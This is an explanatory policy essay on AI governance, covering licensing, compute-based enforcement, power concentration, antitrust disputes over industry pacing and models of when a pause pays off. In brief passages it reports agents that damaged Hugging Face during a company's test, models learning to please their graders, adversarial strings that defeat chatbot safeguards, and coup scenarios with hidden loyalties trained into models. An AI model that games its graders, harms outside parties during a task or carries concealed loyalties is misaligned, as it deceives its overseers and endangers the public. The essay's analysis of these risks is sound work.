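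*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that the US government already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. It suggests narrow powers and joint international control to prevent abuse. But the same powers would affect many more people if applied to AI, because nuclear research is a small, specialized field, while people use AI chips in medicine, science and ordinary business.

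Some engineers want chips that stop working unless a regulator regularly renews their permission. This would reduce the need for inspectors, but whoever controlled the permissions could shut down another country's AI during an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. But if every party had to approve, a country that broke the rules could veto its own punishment.

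Force would be the last resort against a country that refused to stop. Barnett thinks leaders worried enough to halt their own AI development would probably also be willing to enforce the halt abroad. That is plausible when the violator is a small state, but bombing a data center in China or the United States would risk nuclear war, so those two countries would need some other way to deter each other. In Gan's model, a country that catches the other cheating resumes its own development, which restarts the race.

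## Whether licensing would concentrate power in a few companies

A license for frontier AI would be easiest to enforce while only a few companies can build frontier models. Critics fear that the license would keep the number of such companies small. They make three independent claims: that licensing shuts out rivals, that dependence on a few similar models spreads each model's flaws widely, and that exclusive control of powerful AI is dangerous in itself.

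### The critics of 2023 and 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor made all three claims in 2023, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argued that a few licensed companies would gain great influence over what people may say to a chatbot and what they come to believe. They also described the lobbying for licenses as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself.

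The same essay argues that nobody could enforce a licensing requirement once training became cheap. This conflicts with the fear that licensing would concentrate power, because a law that everyone evaded wouldn't keep competitors out. Both objections can hold only if law-abiding companies stay out of the market while criminals and foreign developers ignore the requirement.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard replies to the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues. He points out that people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so its developer can't guarantee that it is harmless. He argues that a regulator would therefore let the public use it only through a restricted service. People inside the company would keep the much more powerful full model and could use it to build the next one. Everyone else who wanted power would try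 to steal the model or get a job where they could control it.

Howard's objection to licensing grows stronger the more powerful AI becomes. He thinks licensing would be a bearable mistake if AI turns out to be only moderately powerful, but that the resulting imbalance of power could destroy society if AI becomes as powerful as supporters of licensing fear.

He would regulate how people use AI but not its development, arguing that a model can't hurt anyone until someone uses it. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident weakens this argument, because the agents did their damage during the company's own test, before it had released the main model. He also wrote "We have time", citing an analysis that gave transformative AGI less than a 1% chance by 2043, which now looks much too confident.

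Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, drew on his experience with more than three million radio licenses in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). He wrote that broadcast licenses were supposed to promote competition and a diversity of voices, but that the industry gradually got these obligations weakened or removed, and the licenses came to protect the companies that held them.

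Wheeler's account is good evidence that license conditions can erode. It is weaker evidence that AI licensing would keep new companies out. A radio license has to exclude others because two stations using the same frequency in the same place would interfere with each other, whereas an AI regulator could approve any number of developers. Wheeler still wants a new agency, with enforceable standards for everyone who offers AI. He compares these standards to the FCC's limits on radio signals, which applied even to toys such as a talking Elmo doll.

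### What licensing did to drugs and nuclear power

Drug regulation gives the critics their best evidence on entry. Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs reaching the US market each year fell by more than half after Congress required prior approval in 1962. He saw little sign that the missing drugs would have been ineffective. Regulation probably caused only part of the fall, since Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that research productivity also declined in Britain, though by less, and the rules there were looser.

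Lacy Glenn Thomas's *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) found that regulation made research at small companies far less productive. The largest companies lost little and gained sales because they faced less competition from small ones.

Licenses can also raise prices. Doctors had long prescribed cheap, unapproved versions of the gout drug colchicine. In 2009 the Food and Drug Administration approved one company's version and gave the company several years of exclusive rights, and it later ordered the other versions off the market. *The Curious Case of Colchicine* (Kesselheim and Solomon 2010) reports that the price rose from about 9 cents a pill to $4.85. Patients also benefited, because the company's trial showed that a lower dose worked about as well with fewer side effects. *The Risk We Bear* (Olson 2008) linked faster drug reviews to more reports of serious side effects, which suggests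 that careful review makes drugs safer.

The evidence from nuclear power is more mixed. After 1978 no company ordered a new US reactor for about 30 years, but regulation was only one reason. Demand for electricity also grew slowly, and borrowing was expensive in the early 1980s. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that costs had risen steeply in the United States but fallen in South Korea, which also licenses its reactors. Licensing therefore doesn't necessarily make construction increasingly expensive.

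Ownership of US reactors also became more concentrated from the late 1990s, when many utilities sold theirs. Davis and Wolfram (2012) found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% increase in operating efficiency, and Hausman (2014) found no sign that the sales made reactors less safe. This counts against the idea that concentration makes companies careless, at least when a strong regulator inspects every plant. But these companies had little power over prices, because they sold the same electricity as coal and gas plants.

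Neither industry closely resembles frontier AI. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) estimated that human trials, which companies need for approval, made up nearly 70% of their direct spending on each successful drug. In frontier AI the biggest expense is computing power, and its cost already excludes most firms. The Institute for Security and Technology counted roughly five frontier labs in June 2026, when no license requirement existed. If a newcomer had to spend $5 billion to build a competitive model and another $100 million on tests, security and lawyers for a license, the license would raise the cost of entry by only 2%.

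Delay could matter more than these expenses. If a model stays competitive for a year, a three-month review uses up a quarter of that time. An established company can keep selling its previous model during the review, but a newcomer may have nothing to sell.

Makers of open-weight models, whatever their size, would have the hardest time meeting licensing requirements. Howard points out that they can't offer the same safety guarantees as a closed company, even with an identical model, because anyone can modify their model after release. A strict license could therefore remove the competitors that do most to keep closed companies' prices down.

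### Would the current bills limit the number of builders?

In comparing the three main federal bills, Hashim and colleagues mention no cap on the number of developers. Even the MONITOR Act's licensing system would let newcomers qualify, which the MAGIC plan would not.

Lawmakers have also tried to exempt small firms. A June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would require public safety frameworks only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to ArcaMax. SB 27's spending threshold has a similar effect. These thresholds largely address the complaint that regulation would crush startups, but they would exempt a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply.

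The bills could still reduce the number of developers indirectly. If MONITOR's outside verification organizations had too few experts, developers would have to wait for verification, and the companies with the most money could withstand the longest delays. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are so few labs, government testers might be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch.

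### One flaw in many products

In their 2023 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor said that when many products depend on one model, the result is a monoculture, like a region where every farmer plants the same crop. They were concerned about hiring as well as security. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the same good applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If all five use the same model and make the same mistakes, the chance is 20%.

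More companies would help less than this calculation suggests, because their models resemble one another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that strings of text designed to defeat the safeguards of open models sometimes worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude too.

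Monoculture is a problem, but licensing would add to it only modestly. The market has already produced a few similar models, partly because developers train them on much of the same data. Licensing could make models more alike if every developer trained its models to pass the same official tests.

### AI-enabled coups

The fear of exclusive control is that license holders, or the officials above them, could use their models to seize power. People who seize a government have always needed many others to cooperate, and a plot can fail if enough soldiers and civil servants refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of those soldiers and civil servants.

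A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. A developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later adopts, and if that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Or a small group could have sole access to AI far better than everyone else's at hacking, designing weapons and planning.

No one has carried out a coup by replacing soldiers and officials with AI, so this scenario is also a thought experiment. It needs fewer assumptions about AI's motives than the paperclip maximizer, because the desire for power comes from people, who have staged coups throughout history. But it requires AI that can do those jobs reliably, which today's models can't.

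A license could increase or reduce this danger, depending on its design. Suppose a company finishes a better model every three months, and approval for release takes six. If the license doesn't cover internal use, the company's staff will use models two generations ahead of the public's. If AI is improving quickly, that could be a large advantage. A rule that also limits internal use would narrow the gap.

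A license also gives outsiders the right to inspect a company's AI models and how they are used. Inspectors could search models for hidden loyalties and check who was using the most capable ones, and for what. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits of this kind, along with sharing powerful capabilities among several groups so that no single group controls them. But inspectors who report to a president offer little protection against a coup by that president, so courts and legislators would also need access to their findings.

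Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that AI could help people build biological weapons. But in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he objects that a handful of private companies increasingly decide who may work on frontier AI. This is happening without a licensing law, so rejecting such a law wouldn't solve the problem.

### One project or several

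Some supporters of strict control see having few developers as an advantage. If five developers each had an independent 2% risk of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. With only one such developer, the total would be 2%, but this advantage would disappear if having no rivals to catch its mistakes raised that developer's risk to 9.6%.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the extreme case, in which all Western work on AGI moves into one project. It argues that this would probably reduce racing among Western companies, but that the effect on the race with China is uncertain. Pooling the West's computing power might give it a bigger lead and more time to be careful, or it might provoke China to speed up and pool its own. A single project would have fewer systems to secure, but thieves would have more reason to attack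 it.

The clearest effect of a single Western project would be to concentrate power. No other Western developer would have comparable technology or the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and the project would work closely with the US government. Lawmakers could require the project to let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, but it could abandon that policy once it was powerful enough. When there are several developers, competition forces each one to sell its best products. Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, though it calls this very uncertain. The objection about power applies less strongly to licensing, which can leave several developers in business.

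Public ownership would keep private companies from holding this power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first AGI project might end up governing the world, it would be better for a coalition of democracies to lead it, under a temporary arrangement with fixed voting shares for each country. Bostrom prefers open global investment, in which people around the world can own shares in AGI companies, and considers this a reason to resist nationalization. A company owned by millions of shareholders would spread the profits widely, but its executives would still control the models. A national project would put the models under the same government that commands the army, which is what Davidson and colleagues worry about. Abusing a coalition's models would at least require several governments to cooperate.

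### Who would capture the regulator?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. Critics had reason to suspect this motive in the licensing proposals of 2023. Altman asked for licenses while OpenAI was in the lead, and Howard noted that many of the people who wrote the white paper had ties to OpenAI or Google. He thought a licensing board would be an obvious target for capture because it would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world.

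The companies' later behavior doesn't fit this theory very well. If licenses were mainly a way to exclude rivals, the leading companies would likely have kept asking for them. OpenAI instead came to favor evaluations that can't block a release, and Hashim considered Anthropic's leaked draft bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. An industry can also capture regulation by making the rules too weak to restrain anyone, and in 2026 there is better evidence of this than of an attempt to exclude rivals.

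Supporters of strict rules share the concern. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked senators to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for stronger state laws to remain in force. These measures would make it harder for companies to capture the regulator, but an agency might still depend on them for information.

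### When companies agree to slow down

If the government doesn't limit AI development, the companies could try to do it together, but antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree to. When Amodei called for pacing on September 12, 2026, he asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favorably in public the same day, though Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety.

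Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Each company is free to slow down on its own, so the case will depend largely on whether the plaintiffs can show that a set of public statements amounted to an agreement. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

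Some senators had already tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supported legislation so that fear of lawsuits wouldn't deter companies from legitimate security work. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the companies' request a ruse. The Trump administration also criticized the request as "moat-digging", or building a barrier against competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies seeking both regulation and exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

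Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. The Justice Department can tell companies in a business review letter whether it would challenge a plan, and the FTC can issue an advisory opinion. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller likewise thinks companies already have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate over an exemption suggests.

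Under antitrust law, sharing test results or warning one another about attacks is much easier for AI companies to defend than agreeing to delay new models. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about a professional society that barred engineers from competing on price. The society said price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the claim that competition itself was the problem. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. A law that imposed the same limit on all of them would avoid this problem, and another of the experts concluded that the best policy was to regulate AI in advance.

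## What a delay would buy and what it would cost

In September 2026, after Bernie Sanders demanded an immediate pause in AI development, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied, "Pause to do what?" According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), Patel argued that a pause could make an AI takeover more likely if researchers had only weaker models to study, if less careful builders took over development, or if companies made a sudden leap once the pause ended.

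### What people could do with the time

The most commonly cited benefit of a delay is more time for alignment research, much of which doesn't need stronger models. For example, researchers could study how training produced the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and test whether other companies' models also learn to please their graders.

Human researchers may be too few and too slow for the harder alignment problems. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, hopes AI systems can do much of the work. (He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) A pause that shut down the large data centers would take away the computing power those systems need. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather use the time to make people intelligent enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on biological brains. Copying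 a human brain in software might eventually be faster, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on that.

Paul Christiano says a delay would give companies time to improve security. He told Dwarkesh Patel that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and American companies could then no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. Without a slowdown, he sees a one-in-three chance that AI will be able to overthrow the government within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if companies proceed as fast as they can. Security is a good purpose for a pause because outsiders can measure progress by trying to break in, while nobody has an equally direct test for alignment.

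Governments could use a delay to hire testers and develop the monitoring devices that an agreement with China would need. Voters could decide whether they want superintelligence at all, but they may learn little from a pause that starts too early. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, has the headline quotation "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

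### How a slowdown can backfire

Carlsmith separates slowdowns that one developer can carry out alone from those that bind several. A company with a lead can use the time for safety work and still be first. This needs no regulator, but it ends when a rival catches up, and Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that any lead is currently a matter of months. A company without a lead can drop out and publish safety research while the others continue. For a longer slowdown, governments have to bind several developers, through laws at home and through treaties or threats abroad.

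A longer slowdown creates the danger of a sudden jump. Suppose a pause stops large training runs for two years while chip production and research on algorithms continue. If the compute available for a training run kept growing fivefold a year and training methods became three times as efficient each year, a company could then start a run with effectively

(5 × 3)² = 225

times as much compute as the last one. Without the pause, developers would have passed through several generations of models on the way and could have found faults in each. Regulators could reduce the jump by raising the permitted size in steps. Carlsmith favors rules that apply at every new level of capability, so that safety doesn't depend on solving everything during one pause.

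A slowdown could also give the lead to a less careful builder. Carlsmith imagines two rival countries, such as the United States and China, and supposes that the chance of extinction is 50% if the United States builds superintelligence first, 60% if China does, and 10% if neither rushes. The United States would rather win a race than lose one, but if China is going slowly, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%. Each country can therefore have good reason to keep an agreement as long as it expects the other to do so. A government that didn't believe in the danger might rush anyway. Carlsmith also thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that a slowdown might help an authoritarian state gain permanent dominance.

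The officials who enforced a slowdown might misuse their power. At a panel in November, Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in frontier training. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". Carlsmith worries less about national regulators, which can approve AI without building it, just as aviation regulators approve aircraft. An international body would be harder to trust. To judge a new American model, its inspectors might need to see valuable secrets, which Chinese inspectors could pass on to their own government. The countries could avoid this by approving no new models, or by sharing everything in one project, but that project would control the most powerful AI.

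Bostrom adds that a pause with an exemption for national security would push AI work into the military, where the public would have less oversight of it.

### Benefits that would come later

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them. He compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. During a pause, researchers could still make medical progress with existing models and specialized AI, but the largest benefits might come later.

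The economic loss could be large too. In one model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) assumes that advanced AI would raise annual growth from 2% to 10%. A one-year delay would then leave income in every later year about 7% lower than without the delay (1.02 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.93). Jones chose 10% to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and US productivity figures don't yet show anything like it.

A pause might also end much of the investment in AI, since companies buy chips partly to build better models. Bostrom lists a recession among the possible results. Under most proposals, companies could still earn money from existing models. Investors could also plan around a fixed end date more easily than around a pause that Congress might extend. If investment did collapse, fewer unused chips would pile up and a sudden jump after the pause would be less likely, so opponents of a pause can't give both objections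 full weight.

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues there is a considerable chance that society would impose a ban that in practice never ends, and compares it to bans on altering human genomes, which governments may never lift. Bostrom suggests this could happen if the officials in charge were always fairly young and healthy, because they might postpone the launch each time the date came around. But the pause in recombinant DNA research ended after about seven months, and the one in gain-of-function research after about three years.

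### The break-even point

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would either kill everyone or end all deaths at once. A year's delay would then cost 60 million lives, so to save lives among people now living, it would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than

60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points.

Waiting a year for safety work would save lives if the work cut the risk from 20% to 19%, but would lead to more deaths if it cut the risk only to 19.5%. With a risk near 20%, the exact break-even reduction is about 0.6 percentage points, because a fifth of those who died during the wait would, on average, have died in the catastrophe anyway. By the simpler calculation, which ignores this overlap, the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock expected from a 60-day waiting period would have to cut the risk by about 0.26 points to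 break even.

The threshold depends on what AI would achieve and whose lives count. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would result in 6 million more deaths. Even that figure may overstate the loss, since most people who die in a given year are old. If each person saved gained 10 years of life, and extinction took 40 years from the average person, the delay would result in 60 million lost years of life, compared with 320 billion for extinction.

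Extinction is a greater loss if future generations are counted. If 800 billion people would be born later should humanity survive, sixty million deaths would be a tiny fraction of the lives lost to extinction. But a delay would also leave those future lives at risk from other disasters, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Carlsmith uses a figure of 0.1% a year for the risk of existential catastrophes unrelated to AI. If superintelligence would remove that risk, the threshold rises again.

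| What superintelligence would do | Who or what counts | Cut in extinction risk needed for a year's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| End all deaths | Lives of people now living | 0.75 |
| Prevent a tenth of deaths | Lives of people now living | 0.075 |
| Prevent a tenth of deaths, adding 10 years to each life saved | Years of life for people now living | 0.02 |
| End all deaths | Present and future lives | 0.007 |
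| End all deaths and remove other existential risks | Present and future lives | 0.11 |

Carlsmith thinks safety work could easily cut the risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage points a year for at least several years, though perhaps not for decades. No one can measure a change that small in a risk that experts can't reliably estimate. Still, the calculation is useful against extreme positions. If the whole risk were 0.5%, no delay could meet the 0.75-point threshold. Carlsmith therefore criticizes people who would pause over a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast research is reducing it, or who would resume only after a formal proof of safety.

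People also differ widely in how much added safety they would need to justify a delay. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year, and a 90-year-old has roughly a 15% chance. If both cared only about their own survival, a small gain in safety would justify a year's delay for the 20-year-old but not for the 90-year-old.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom considers only the interests of people now living. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left and that a successful superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. At that rate people would live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching immediately is then better than never launching if

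(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. These figures count against a permanent ban but not against a pause, because they compare launching now with never launching.

To find the best date, Bostrom assumes that safety work reduces the remaining risk by the same proportion every year. The best wait is then

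(1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*) ÷ (*m* − *n*)],

where *p* is the initial risk, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m* and *n* are the yearly death rates before and after launch. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year (*r* ≈ 0.105), the best wait is 8 months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is about 9 years. If safety work halves the risk each year, the waits are 2.6 and 3.9 years. With a 5% risk that falls by a tenth each year, it is best to launch at once.

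The results depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year (1 ÷ 40), which would mean 200 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion, more than three times the real number. Carlsmith also considers this rate too high. At 0.75%, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from 8 months to about 11 years. The 0.75% rate is too low, because people now living will die at a higher rate as they age, but the 8-month figure is still not a sound basis for policy.

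Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because they can then study that system directly. He would therefore move quickly toward AGI and pause for a few months or years before full deployment, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, disagrees about the timing, arguing that by the time AI reached human level, companies would have more to gain from continuing and progress might be too fast for governments to react.

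Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the comments on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he said he wouldn't argue that considering only existing people is the correct approach. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless read the paper as a case for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A model that takes humanity's long-term future into account can also justify some risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

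### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simpler model, advanced AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a fixed yearly risk of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

yearly growth ÷ yearly risk > value of a year of life.

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of average consumption, and puts it at about 6 in the United States ($250,000 ÷ $40,000). If the yearly risk is 1%, the left side of the inequality is 10, which is more than 6, so society should continue. If the risk is 2%, the left side is 5, which is less than 6, so society should stop at once.

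In the first case, how long society should keep using the AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income is equally valuable, society should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer while accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling is worth only half as much as the one before, it should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk has reached 4%.

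In a second model, the risk comes all at once, and AI may also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. The table shows the highest risk that would be worth taking.

| Value of each doubling of income, compared with the one before | Growth rises from 2% to 10% | Growth rises and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|
| Almost the same | 35% | 57% |
| Half | 4.9% | 29% |
| A quarter | 1.9% | 26.5% |

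Longer lives matter so much because people who are already rich gain little from more money but still value more years of life. In the middle row, even infinite income without longer lives would justify a risk of only about 7%.

When Jones gives much more weight to the future, that 7% limit falls to about 3%, but if AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 91%. In the break-even calculation, by contrast, counting future generations usually makes a delay easier to justify. The results differ because Jones compares using AI with never using it. Never using it would deny every later generation the longer lives, whereas a year's delay would only postpone them. His model is therefore more informative about a permanent ban than about a pause, and he acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential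 Risk’*, added pauses to the model, and a correction in August 2025 found that some pauses were worthwhile.

### Three standards for deciding

All these calculations rank policies by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. By this standard, licensing can be worthwhile even if the tests are poor. Suppose a new system has a 20% chance of being one that would kill everyone. A three-month test that caught one such system in 20 would cut the risk by one percentage point, to about 19%, if the regulator blocked every system that failed. In those three months, about 0.19% of the population would die from other causes. A short pause is worthwhile if safety work progresses fast enough. A permanent ban makes sense only if the risk is very high and research can hardly reduce it.

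Under the precautionary principle, a government needs less evidence before it acts. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental harm. Applied to AI, this supports a license and probably a short pause. A stricter version forbids an activity until someone proves it safe, which could mean banning superintelligence forever. Jones gives one reason to be stricter than his own model, which treats the certain death of 10% of people as equal to a 10% chance that everyone dies. Many people consider the second worse. But strict precaution can also count against a ban, because superintelligence might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war.

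A third approach is to prefer steps that people can undo. Carlsmith supports "building the brakes", meaning that governments should develop the ability to stop AI before they know whether they will need it. Tests fit this approach because officials can respond to the results. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 because officials can launch sooner when a system passes. Testing works only if they are willing to delay a system that fails.

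| Standard | License | Short pause | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Yes, if the tests prevent more deaths than the delay causes | Yes, if the risk falls fast enough | Only if the risk is very high and research can hardly reduce it |
| Strict precaution | Only if developers must prove safety | Yes, but not enough if it ends without such proof | Yes, unless it leaves people exposed to comparable dangers |
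| Reversible steps | Yes, especially before the release of open weights | Yes, with an end date and limits on the jump afterwards | No, unless future governments can realistically lift it |

The standards disagree most about a permanent ban. Expected value and reversibility can both support a license or a short pause, whether the risk is 5% or 50%. Supporters of a permanent ban would also have to show that later research could not make superintelligence safe enough. A preference for reversible steps is no reason to let companies proceed while governments wait for better evidence, because a later legislature could repeal even a permanent ban, and extinction is irreversible. If Christiano is right that dangerous AI could exist within a year, a government that waits may lose the chance to set up a way to halt development.
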